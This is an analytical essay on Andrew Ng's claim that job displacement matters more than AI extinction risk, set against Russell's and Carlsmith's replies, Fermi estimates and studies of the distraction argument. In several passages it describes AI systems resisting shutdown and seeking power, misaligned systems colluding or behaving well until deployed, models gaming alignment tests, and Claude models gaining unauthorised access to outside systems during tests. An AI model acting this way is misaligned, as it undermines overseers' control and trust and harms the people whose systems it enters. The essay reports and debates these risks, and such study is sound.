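# Andrew Ng's argument that job displacement, not killer robots, is the real AI risk

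## What did Andrew Ng argue, and in what setting?

Andrew Ng is a Stanford computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns from examples. He co-founded the Google Brain research project and the online education company Coursera, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017, and now writes in The Batch, a weekly AI newsletter. Since early 2015 Ng has argued that fear of AI destroying humanity is premature and distracts from nearer harms, above all the loss of jobs. He still rejects the fear of extinction, which he called vastly exaggerated in an interview covered by SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). His view on jobs has shifted, and in 2026 he began to call forecasts of mass unemployment overblown too.

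### The setting in early 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far smarter than any human. Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking issued public warnings in the same months, and by December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the media were "buzzing" with the idea that AI might be an existential threat. An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Musk used the most heated language. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, quotes him as saying that AI research was "summoning the demon". Hawking was more measured. In answers to Reddit users that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, he said that researchers had no consensus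 on when human-level AI would come and that he wanted people to prepare early for something distant, so he did not think the software of the day was dangerous.

Ng made his first widely reported comments on the question at two California conferences in the last week of January 2015. He was already a celebrity in the field. Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, described admiring computer scientists mobbing him as he left the stage. In Forbes, Hof's (2015) *Now, Even Artificial Intelligence Gurus Fret That AI Will Steal Our Jobs* reported Ng's point that the United States took 200 years to go from 98 percent of its workers in farming to 2 percent. That was slow enough for farmers to keep farming while their descendants trained for other work. Self-driving vehicles, he suggested, could put five million truck drivers out of work much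 faster. He dismissed the worry about superintelligence as "a distraction."

### The interview with the Mars remark

A month later the news site Fusion published an interview with Ng that contains nearly the whole argument. It is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Siegel (2015) linked to it from the robotics site Robohub on 27 February 2015.

The interviewer began with Musk and Hawking. Speaking as someone who built and shipped AI products, Ng replied, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." He said computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful in search engines and speech recognition, but he distinguished this from sentience, and most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to that. The interviewer then asked him to project forty years of faster computers and better programs. Ng answered that human-level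 AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". As evidence, he said that systems for translating English into Chinese had been trained on far more parallel text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that humans must learn very differently. The interviewer noted, fairly, that this did not answer the question about forty years.

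The interview became famous for Ng's comparison of preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said he worked on neither, for the same reason. People who quote the remark usually leave out his explanation. Hundreds of years from now, he said, humans may have colonised Mars, and overpopulation there may be a pressing problem, with people dying of pollution. Someone might ask how he could not care about them, and his answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Evil AI might likewise arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

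Ng's explanation contains two separate reasons: the problem was far in the future, and he could not see what practical work a researcher would do on it. He did not say that dangerous AI was impossible. On the related question of machine creativity, he saw too much "mysticism" in talk of human creativity and expected computers to be creative some day.

The reporter then paraphrases Ng as saying that the bigger worry was the job market, where smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Job displacement here means that workers lose their particular jobs to automation, whether or not total employment falls.

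Ng repeated the Mars line for years in slightly different words. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post, quotes another version from 2015, in which he allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future". A shorter form circulates more widely: "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The physicist Max Tegmark, in a passage collected by Quotewise, cites that form as an eloquent statement of what he calls the techno-skeptic position. In 2018 Ford asked Ng about a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly and becomes superintelligent very quickly. Ng saw no significant risk of that, just as he did not expect Mars to become "overpopulated overnight". His comparison therefore depends on an assumption that the short form leaves out, which is that people will see the problem coming.

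### What "killer robots" means here

Ng used "killer robots" to mean AI systems that turn against humanity of their own accord, like the Terminator. He associated them with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he said general intelligence "makes people picture the evil, killer robots", while almost all recent projects had AI doing specialised tasks. Many people use the term differently, for autonomous weapons such as drones or guns that select and attack targets without a human decision. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who campaigns on the subject, told Intagliata in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* that "we are not talking about Terminator" but about much simpler machines, at most a few years away.

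The two meanings are easy to confuse. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes an open letter in which 116 technology figures urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, then quotes the Mars remark as the view of someone less concerned. Ng's remark does not apply to such weapons, which are not centuries away. When Ford asked him directly about these weapons, Ng said only that the internal combustion engine, electricity and integrated circuits had all been useful to the military too, and that AI was no different.

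Researchers who fear extinction mostly worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, and about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Neither requires malice or consciousness, so Ng's word "evil" does not describe them well. Ng also made different claims in different interviews, and a person could accept any one of them and doubt the others. In 2015 he saw no path to software turning evil, in March 2017 no clear path to sentience, and in July 2017 no clear path to AI surpassing human-level intelligence.

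### How the claim sharpened

In the Fusion interview, Ng was mostly explaining how he chose to spend his own time. He was still relaxed about other people's choices in March 2016, telling a conference that he did not "object to people starting committees to study this", though he did not want to sit on one. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) also reports that he predicted at that event that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years".

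Ng took a harder line in writing the same year. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted, he wrote that fears of evil AI were leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He named job displacement as the most notable of the problems AI would really cause, and added that the people who create AI should take responsibility for solving them. The misallocation claim is about public money and attention, so it needs evidence that a remark about his own research agenda would not, but Ng gave no example of a misallocated budget.

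At Stanford's business school in March 2017 he went further. According to Lynch (2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI served to "whitewash" job displacement, which he considered much more serious, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. "Whitewash" is Lynch's word for what he said. If it is accurate, Ng was now implying that someone was deliberately covering up the problem, whereas a distraction can be innocent. He did not say who, and he named companies that he thought profited from the fear only in later years.

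Ng explained why he thought job losses were being overlooked. At a Harvard Business Review event in July 2017, covered by VentureBeat, he described private conversations with business leaders whose planned products would "wipe out tens of thousands of jobs in a single company". He said many of the people in those jobs did not understand AI and so did not know "that they're in the crosshairs". Nobody outside those conversations can check his account, but it is the most concrete support he offered for the view that displacement was near and neglected. By 2018 he was calling job loss "the biggest ethical problem facing AI" and telling Ford that talk of killer robots "distracts leaders" from a harder and more important conversation about work.

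Ng's argument sharpened unevenly, since he was already using the word "distraction" in January 2015. One of his main examples also weakened over time. He had used the five million truck drivers to illustrate sudden displacement, but in 2018 he expected self-driving cars outside carefully mapped areas to be "a long way off, possibly multiple decades".

### What Ng proposed to do about jobs

Ng's remedies all involve education, though his confidence in it rose over time. In January 2015 he doubted that retraining could work quickly enough. School systems had never had to retrain large numbers of adults, and he called online courses such as Coursera's "our best shot" but considered them insufficient. In 2018, when Vara (2018) asked him in *Q&A* what would happen to middle-skilled factory workers, he replied, "Frankly, I really don't see a solution other than education." By then Ng had founded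 a second online teaching venture, deeplearning.ai, so he had a commercial interest in that answer as well as long experience of the subject.

In 2016 Ng suggested some form of basic income, with the government paying people a living wage, but he doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better. This became his standing proposal, a conditional basic income in which the state supports unemployed people on condition that they study. He thought there was dignity in work and that unconditional payments were at odds with it. He also feared that unconditional payments would trap more people in low-wage gig work. He argued that people who studied and found better jobs would contribute to the taxes that fund the scheme. He told Vara that people tend to optimise for the short term, while education has a cost now and a benefit later, so a payment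 could close the gap.

He also considered who could fill shortages in healthcare, teaching and wind-turbine maintenance, and wondered whether some master welders could become turbine technicians. He conceded to VentureBeat that the new jobs might be in the wrong places, and that a master welder whose identity rests on the respect of other welders may find it painful to start again as a novice. He did not think companies could manage all this alone, and told Marketplace in 2017 that parts of it "really need the support of government".

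### The argument as four premises

Ng never laid his case out in steps. His statements from 2015 to 2018 nevertheless rest on four premises:

1. There is no realistic path from AI, as people now build it, to human extinction.
2. Work on preventing AI-caused extinction is unproductive today.
3. Talk of AI extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI causes now. (This is the distraction argument.)
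4. Job displacement is large, near and neglected.

Ng said he could see no path from current software to human extinction, but he allowed that one might open in a few centuries. Work on preventing extinction would be pointless if no path existed at all, but early work on a distant problem could still be useful. It is also possible that the danger is close and nobody knows how to reduce it, in which case Ng would be right that the work is futile even though he was wrong about the path. Evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave helps show whether a path exists, while judging whether the work is productive requires looking at what safety researchers have produced.

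The distraction argument is about what gets attention in newspapers, budgets and legislatures, so its truth does not depend on whether AI could kill everyone. A real danger can crowd out other problems, and an imaginary one might crowd out nothing if people who worry about extinction also worry more about jobs. But as a complaint, the argument also requires one of the first two premises, because if the danger is real and research reduces it, some of the diverted attention is justified. Ng implicitly assumes otherwise when he uses the word "phantom."

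Ng's claim about jobs could be wrong without undermining his Mars remark. He would lose his main example of a more urgent problem, but he also told Ford that bias in AI was a major issue. The claim could also be partly wrong, since displacement might be large but slow, or near but small. "Neglected" looks like the weakest part even for 2015, because Hof found that AI researchers rarely worried in public about destroying jobs, but that it was easy to find other people who did. Ng was predicting displacement during these years without committing himself to mass unemployment, so steady total employment would not by itself prove him wrong. When he mentioned to Ford the reports that put half of all jobs at risk of automation, he pointed out that the other half were not at risk, and that employers could not fill many of those.

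Ng argued that AI is far too limited to threaten humanity, but also that it is about to take millions of jobs. He reconciled these seemingly conflicting claims by distinguishing specialised AI from general AI. His rule of thumb, as Fortune (2017) reported it, was that if a person can do a mental task in less than a second, AI can probably take it over. Much paid work consists of such tasks, and a machine can do them without understanding anything else. The two claims are consistent as long as AI stays specialised. As it becomes more general, large job losses become more plausible, but so does the possibility that some path leads to catastrophe.

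## Was it too early to work on extinction risk?

Ng's Mars comparison rests on the claims that dangerous AI is a long way off and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a direct reply.

### The asteroid and the missing air

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell allowed for the sake of argument that superhuman AI might be far away. He argued that the right time to start working on the risk depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If the danger is fifty years away and the solution takes sixty, work should have started ten years ago. He used the example of astronomers finding a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. A worldwide project would begin at once rather than in 2068, because nobody could say in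 advance how long the work would take.

Russell also called the analogy false. It appeals partly because nobody seems likely to move billions of people to Mars, but AI researchers are already putting huge resources into ever more capable machines. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. His point has become stronger since. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on AI, he cited a count of eight organisations that had raised $20 billion in three months to develop AGI. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described the leading companies as racing to build self-improving systems, with the aim of reaching superintelligence.

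The asteroid analogy is a weaker answer to Ng's other reason, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Engineers facing an asteroid would know what they had to deflect, but in 2015 nobody could examine the dangerous AI system because it did not exist. One participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the Mars remark ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), thought Ng was right in the ordinary sense of "productive" but noticed that he had not asked whether unproductive work might still be worthwhile.

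Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) told senators that after more than a decade of research, humanity was nowhere near solving alignment. Ng could take that as confirmation that the work began too early. Bourgon instead concluded that the problem might take generations, so nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until researchers had solved it.

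The slow progress fits both readings, and so does the state of the field in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. An earlier start might have produced better methods, but some of them probably couldn't have been developed until there were models to test.

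### Danger without malice

Ng saw no path for software to "turn evil", and distinguished intelligence from sentience. Russell thinks films have taught people to fear the wrong thing. A person who loses at chess to a stronger program loses because the program is more competent, whether or not it feels anything.

Russell argued that people cannot list everything they care about when they give a machine an objective, so they leave something out, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine that plans well enough will also work out that it cannot reach its objective if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes a step towards almost any goal, as does acquiring money or computing power. Russell was answering the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that machines would have no self-preservation instinct unless people built one in. Bourgon drew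 a parallel with the many species that humans have driven to extinction without any hostility, because human goals conflicted with the species' interests.

Ng made a reasonable reply in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), where he wrote that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. Language models do differ from the machines in the Midas story, and Russell acknowledged that developers train them to imitate people without giving them a fixed objective. He considered this worse, because nobody can tell what goals the models have absorbed. He had also argued in 2019 that a machine can understand that its plan causes problems for people and still have no reason to care. The disagreement is therefore about what training makes a system pursue, and showing that the system knows what people want does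 not settle it.

AI has now caused unintended harm in real cases, though these support only part of Russell's argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents can be explained without malice or resistance to shutdown. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others and found none as serious. Practical safety work of this kind was hard to picture in 2015.

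### Ng's timing against the record

Ng was right about the systems of 2015, which were specialised and translated poorly. He said human-level AI would need significantly different ideas, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. Even Bourgon, who expects extinction if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, wrote in 2023 that existing systems posed no existential threat.

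Machines still needed far more text than people do in 2023, when Russell wrote that language models had absorbed thousands of times more than any human. Ng's inference from that gap has held up less well, because the models became broadly capable while still learning from enormous amounts of text.

Ng's forecasts have become shorter. In 2015 he put evil AI "hundreds" or perhaps "thousands" of years away. In a 2026 interview, reported in Huxiu's Chinese article *吴恩达最新访谈*, he said AGI was still decades away or longer. These forecasts are of different events, because AGI might never turn against anyone. But a few decades is roughly how far away Russell's asteroid is, and on that timescale the Mars comparison is no longer a reason to wait.

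Huxiu also reported two tests that Ng uses for AGI. Like a person, an AI system would need to be able to complete a doctoral thesis after five years of learning, and to learn to drive in an unfamiliar, complex environment after tens of minutes of practice, along with much else. This is a strict definition, and a system could be dangerous even if it failed the driving test. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that can plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

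By 2026, AI agents were doing long pieces of skilled work. In a June progress report, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described agents recreating complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

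Greater ability does not mean that catastrophe is likely now. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

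Ng can fairly cite this review, since it comes from people whose job is to look for catastrophic risk. It is less comforting about the future, because the main reason for reassurance disappears as models become more capable. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again judged catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

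### The one-in-ten-million estimate

Ng put a number on the danger in his Senate statement. He used a Fermi estimate, which means splitting a question into steps, guessing a probability for each and multiplying. Ng considered one scenario over the next hundred years:

1. One of the world's top AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Someone might ask it to reduce carbon emissions, for example, and it might decide that killing everyone is the best way. He put this below 0.1 percent, because current systems are good at avoiding accidental harm.
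2. The other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it. He put this below 1 percent, because companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, perhaps through nuclear weapons. He put this below 1 percent, because it would probably have to make the Earth uninhabitable, and strong safeguards surround the tools for doing that.

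The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, human extinction from this cause would take about a billion years on average. Ng described the calculation as hypothetical, called some of his assumptions debatable, and asked for more rigorous studies. He still believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which gives P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). If a leading system has adopted a murderous goal, its developer's tests have presumably failed. Rival developers may well use similar methods and data, so their systems, which were supposed to guard against it, could share the fault. Carlsmith even considers misaligned systems with different goals cooperating against people. The third step also looks easier for a rogue system that nobody has stopped, although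 Ng is right that killing everyone is much harder than causing a terrible disaster.

Another problem with his first figure is that he supports it with the behaviour of current systems, but it has to cover every leading system for a century. Spread evenly, it comes to a chance of only 1 in 100,000 per year. If each year's leading systems instead carried an independent 0.1 percent chance, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

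The table shows how much the answer changes with other inputs. All the inputs except Ng's are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes a population of eight billion.

| Inputs | Rogue goal | Others fail to stop it | Gains the means | Chance per century | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Same first step, related failures later | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
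| 10 percent at each step | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| Likely failure to stop it | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

These rows all describe a single route to extinction. Ng conceded that the rogue system might not be one of the top systems, and he discussed AI-assisted bioweapons separately without giving a probability. Including other routes can only raise the total. His calculation also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which count as existential catastrophes.

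Carlsmith used the same method in 2021, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and got a very different answer. He estimated six steps up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the powerful planning systems described above (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
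4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 percent).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Carlsmith's product is about 5 percent, and he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. Even 5 percent is about 500,000 times Ng's estimate, and it covers a shorter period. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because humanity could be disempowered without everyone dying.

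If we roughly match the steps in the two estimates, Carlsmith's first four multiply to 13.5 percent, about 135 times Ng's chance of a rogue goal. Carlsmith's last two multiply to 38 percent, 3,800 times the 0.01 percent from Ng's last two. So the two men disagree about whether AI will go wrong, but much more about whether anyone would contain it. Carlsmith expected early failures to serve as warnings, and thought they might lead to product recalls, new laws or even bans. But he also expected competition to push less careful developers ahead, and he thought a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after deployment.

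Carlsmith's figure is uncertain too. He reported that plausible low and high inputs moved it between about 1 and 40 percent, and that his central estimate varied with his mood. He listed several ways such estimates can mislead. For example, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and because they hesitate to assign very high probabilities, each extra step tends to lower the result. As a check, he compressed the argument into three steps and again got about 5 percent. He also admitted that the people he talked to most were heavily selected for being worried.

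Ng similarly cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid images of a disaster lead people to overestimate its probability, and he argued against averaging experts' opinions. Agreement among worried researchers may be weaker evidence than it seems. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) attributed that estimate to Evan Hubinger, who called current risks low. Carlsmith thanked Hubinger, among others, for comments, so Hubinger's estimate and Carlsmith's are not independent.

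### Small probabilities and very large harms

An expected death toll is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. Ng's figure gives 800 expected deaths per century. If he is right, research that removed the whole risk would save eight lives a year on average, and it would be fair to call that a poor use of talent. A 1 percent risk gives 80 million expected deaths per century, or 800,000 a year, and research that removed even a small part of it would be very valuable. Neither total includes the future generations that extinction would prevent.

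In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. About 1 commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might destroy humanity. Ng's number happens to be the same, though it is per century rather than per flight. The comparison still shows how little room for error Ng has.

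Official estimates of small risks have been badly wrong before. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Even a small chance of a large error in Ng's estimate matters. Suppose he is 99 percent sure of his estimate and there is a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times his figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that he is mistaken.

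The obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify worrying about anything. Someone can always imagine a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify action, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ng made much the same complaint when he wrote that he could not prove AI harmless, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead aliens to find and destroy us. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities they claim for AI are far from tiny.

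That answer depends on estimates like Carlsmith's, which Ng rejects, so Price's principle cannot settle how large the risk is. It does put more of the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the risk, and an illustrative calculation cannot meet that burden. Researchers can also test AI systems and revise their estimates, which they could not do with the aliens. In 2015 Ng did not know how anyone could work on the problem productively, but by 2023 he was recommending a way to start, asking Congress to fund government agencies to set out realistic scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the chance of each.

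## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument comes in three versions. Talk of extinction might make ordinary people worry less about the harms AI causes now. Such talk might lead lawmakers and funders to neglect those harms, whatever the public thinks. Or companies might spread the fear because they profit from it. Ng has made the claims about lawmakers and companies, but the best experiments test the claim about the public.

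In the 2023 Senate statement that also contained his Fermi estimate, Ng wrote that the leaders of Congress and the White House have "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that sensational worries about catastrophe "may distract them" from products that are actually risky. He listed this among the harms that hype was already causing, but his "may" suggests he was guessing, and he did not name a product that lawmakers had overlooked. His other example of harm was students who stay out of AI because they do not want to contribute to human extinction.

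Ng still argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but job displacement, his first example, does not appear in the statement. The present harms that concerned him included unsafe medical devices, discriminatory underwriting software, disinformation on social media, and perhaps chatbots that pose as a boyfriend or girlfriend and manipulate people for profit.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, has since brought the argument back to jobs. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes him as saying that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he has a thousand other worries about things that are already going to happen. He wants a policy that encourages companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he fears that nobody will discuss it if the panic is all about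 AI killing everyone. Mollick thinks extinction deserves some worry but gets too much attention, whereas Ng calls the danger a phantom. The science writer Philip Ball is more dismissive than Mollick, as the title of Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, shows.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

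One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

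The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first study the same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among people's most pressing concerns after they read the headlines.

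One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They repeated the measurement in the third study, with 4,800 people, and found a rise of 0.11 points that they could not distinguish from zero. The fall was therefore probably a fluke, although nationality might also explain the difference, since half the participants in the second study were British and all those in the third were American.

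Participants saw only five headlines, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. They also rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about all of them at once, whereas a senator with one free afternoon for a hearing has to choose. The experiments are good evidence against a claim about public opinion that Ng has not made, but they provide little evidence about Congress.

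### Lawmakers and funders

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took on the broader argument. They collected versions of it from the media and reconstructed it in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
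2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

The paper acknowledged that investment had soared, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But it argued that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. AI executives were prominent in policy debates, but so are executives in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies typically used their influence to play down risks. The paper found limited evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Whistleblowers had accused OpenAI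 of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, which would be inconsistent with trying to publicise danger.

The part of the distraction argument closest to Ng's claim concerns politicians. Swoboda and colleagues cited California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. They concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument were "largely unsupported", but allowed that there could be some distraction. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction, so people who rank the two risks differently would spend money differently.

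The California example is weaker than it looks, because Newsom could veto the catastrophic-risk bill only after legislators had spent time debating and passing it, and Ng says that time is scarce. His argument depends only on legislators having limited time, not on investment, executives or corporate framing. Swoboda and colleagues answer that attention is not always zero-sum, because concern about one risk from AI can lead people to look at others. That is plausible, but it has to be shown case by case.

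One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the paper's examples for themselves.

Most of the figures on money and public interest come from 2023, when extinction risk became a mainstream subject. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms held steady or grew. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million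 for work on AI's current harms.

Some of the evidence from 2023 favours Ng. After adjustment for general interest in AI, people tended to search Google less about copyright when they searched more about extinction. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits focus on global warming and leave air pollution to others. None of these figures shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in everything about AI was growing that year, and present harms might otherwise have received a larger share of it.

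Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Ng's Senate statement cites on another point, used to make the distraction argument. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong. He considered the effects on individual opinions and on groups that lobby for policy separately, and thought that neither fear had come true. He believed that since Biden's order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

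Talk of extinction has become much louder since then. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a post by an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September reached 150 million views. Comparable figures on hearings, bills or grants in 2026 are hard to find, so Mollick could be right about this period even if the argument was wrong in 2023. Washington's reaction has been partly hostile. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." But officials who try to calm these fears still spend time on them.

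### Who profits from the fear

In the Senate statement, Ng conceded that some people who warn of catastrophe are sincere, but said three groups had an incentive to exaggerate. By his account, large companies want licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Non-profits can raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured", and individuals gain visibility, which brings speaking fees.

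The argument about companies is that strict rules could protect the biggest AI companies from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A licence or a long safety report may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and people who give their software away have no sales to pay for it. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes Ng as saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Ng repeated the charge to Bloomberg TV in September 2026. He called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and said that the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom, for publicity and to shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin attributed the new wave of warnings to imitation rather than coordination.

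Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, answered Ng in 2023. He described Ng's view as the claim that extinction risk was "a big-tech conspiracy", and responded, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." This is a good reply to people who think companies invented the idea, but a weaker one to Ng, who had said that some companies were using the fear. They could do that even if Hinton was sincere and correct. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point when he told Hinton that he was "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to shut down open research. LeCun also granted, according to VentureBeat, that some technology leaders were genuinely worried.

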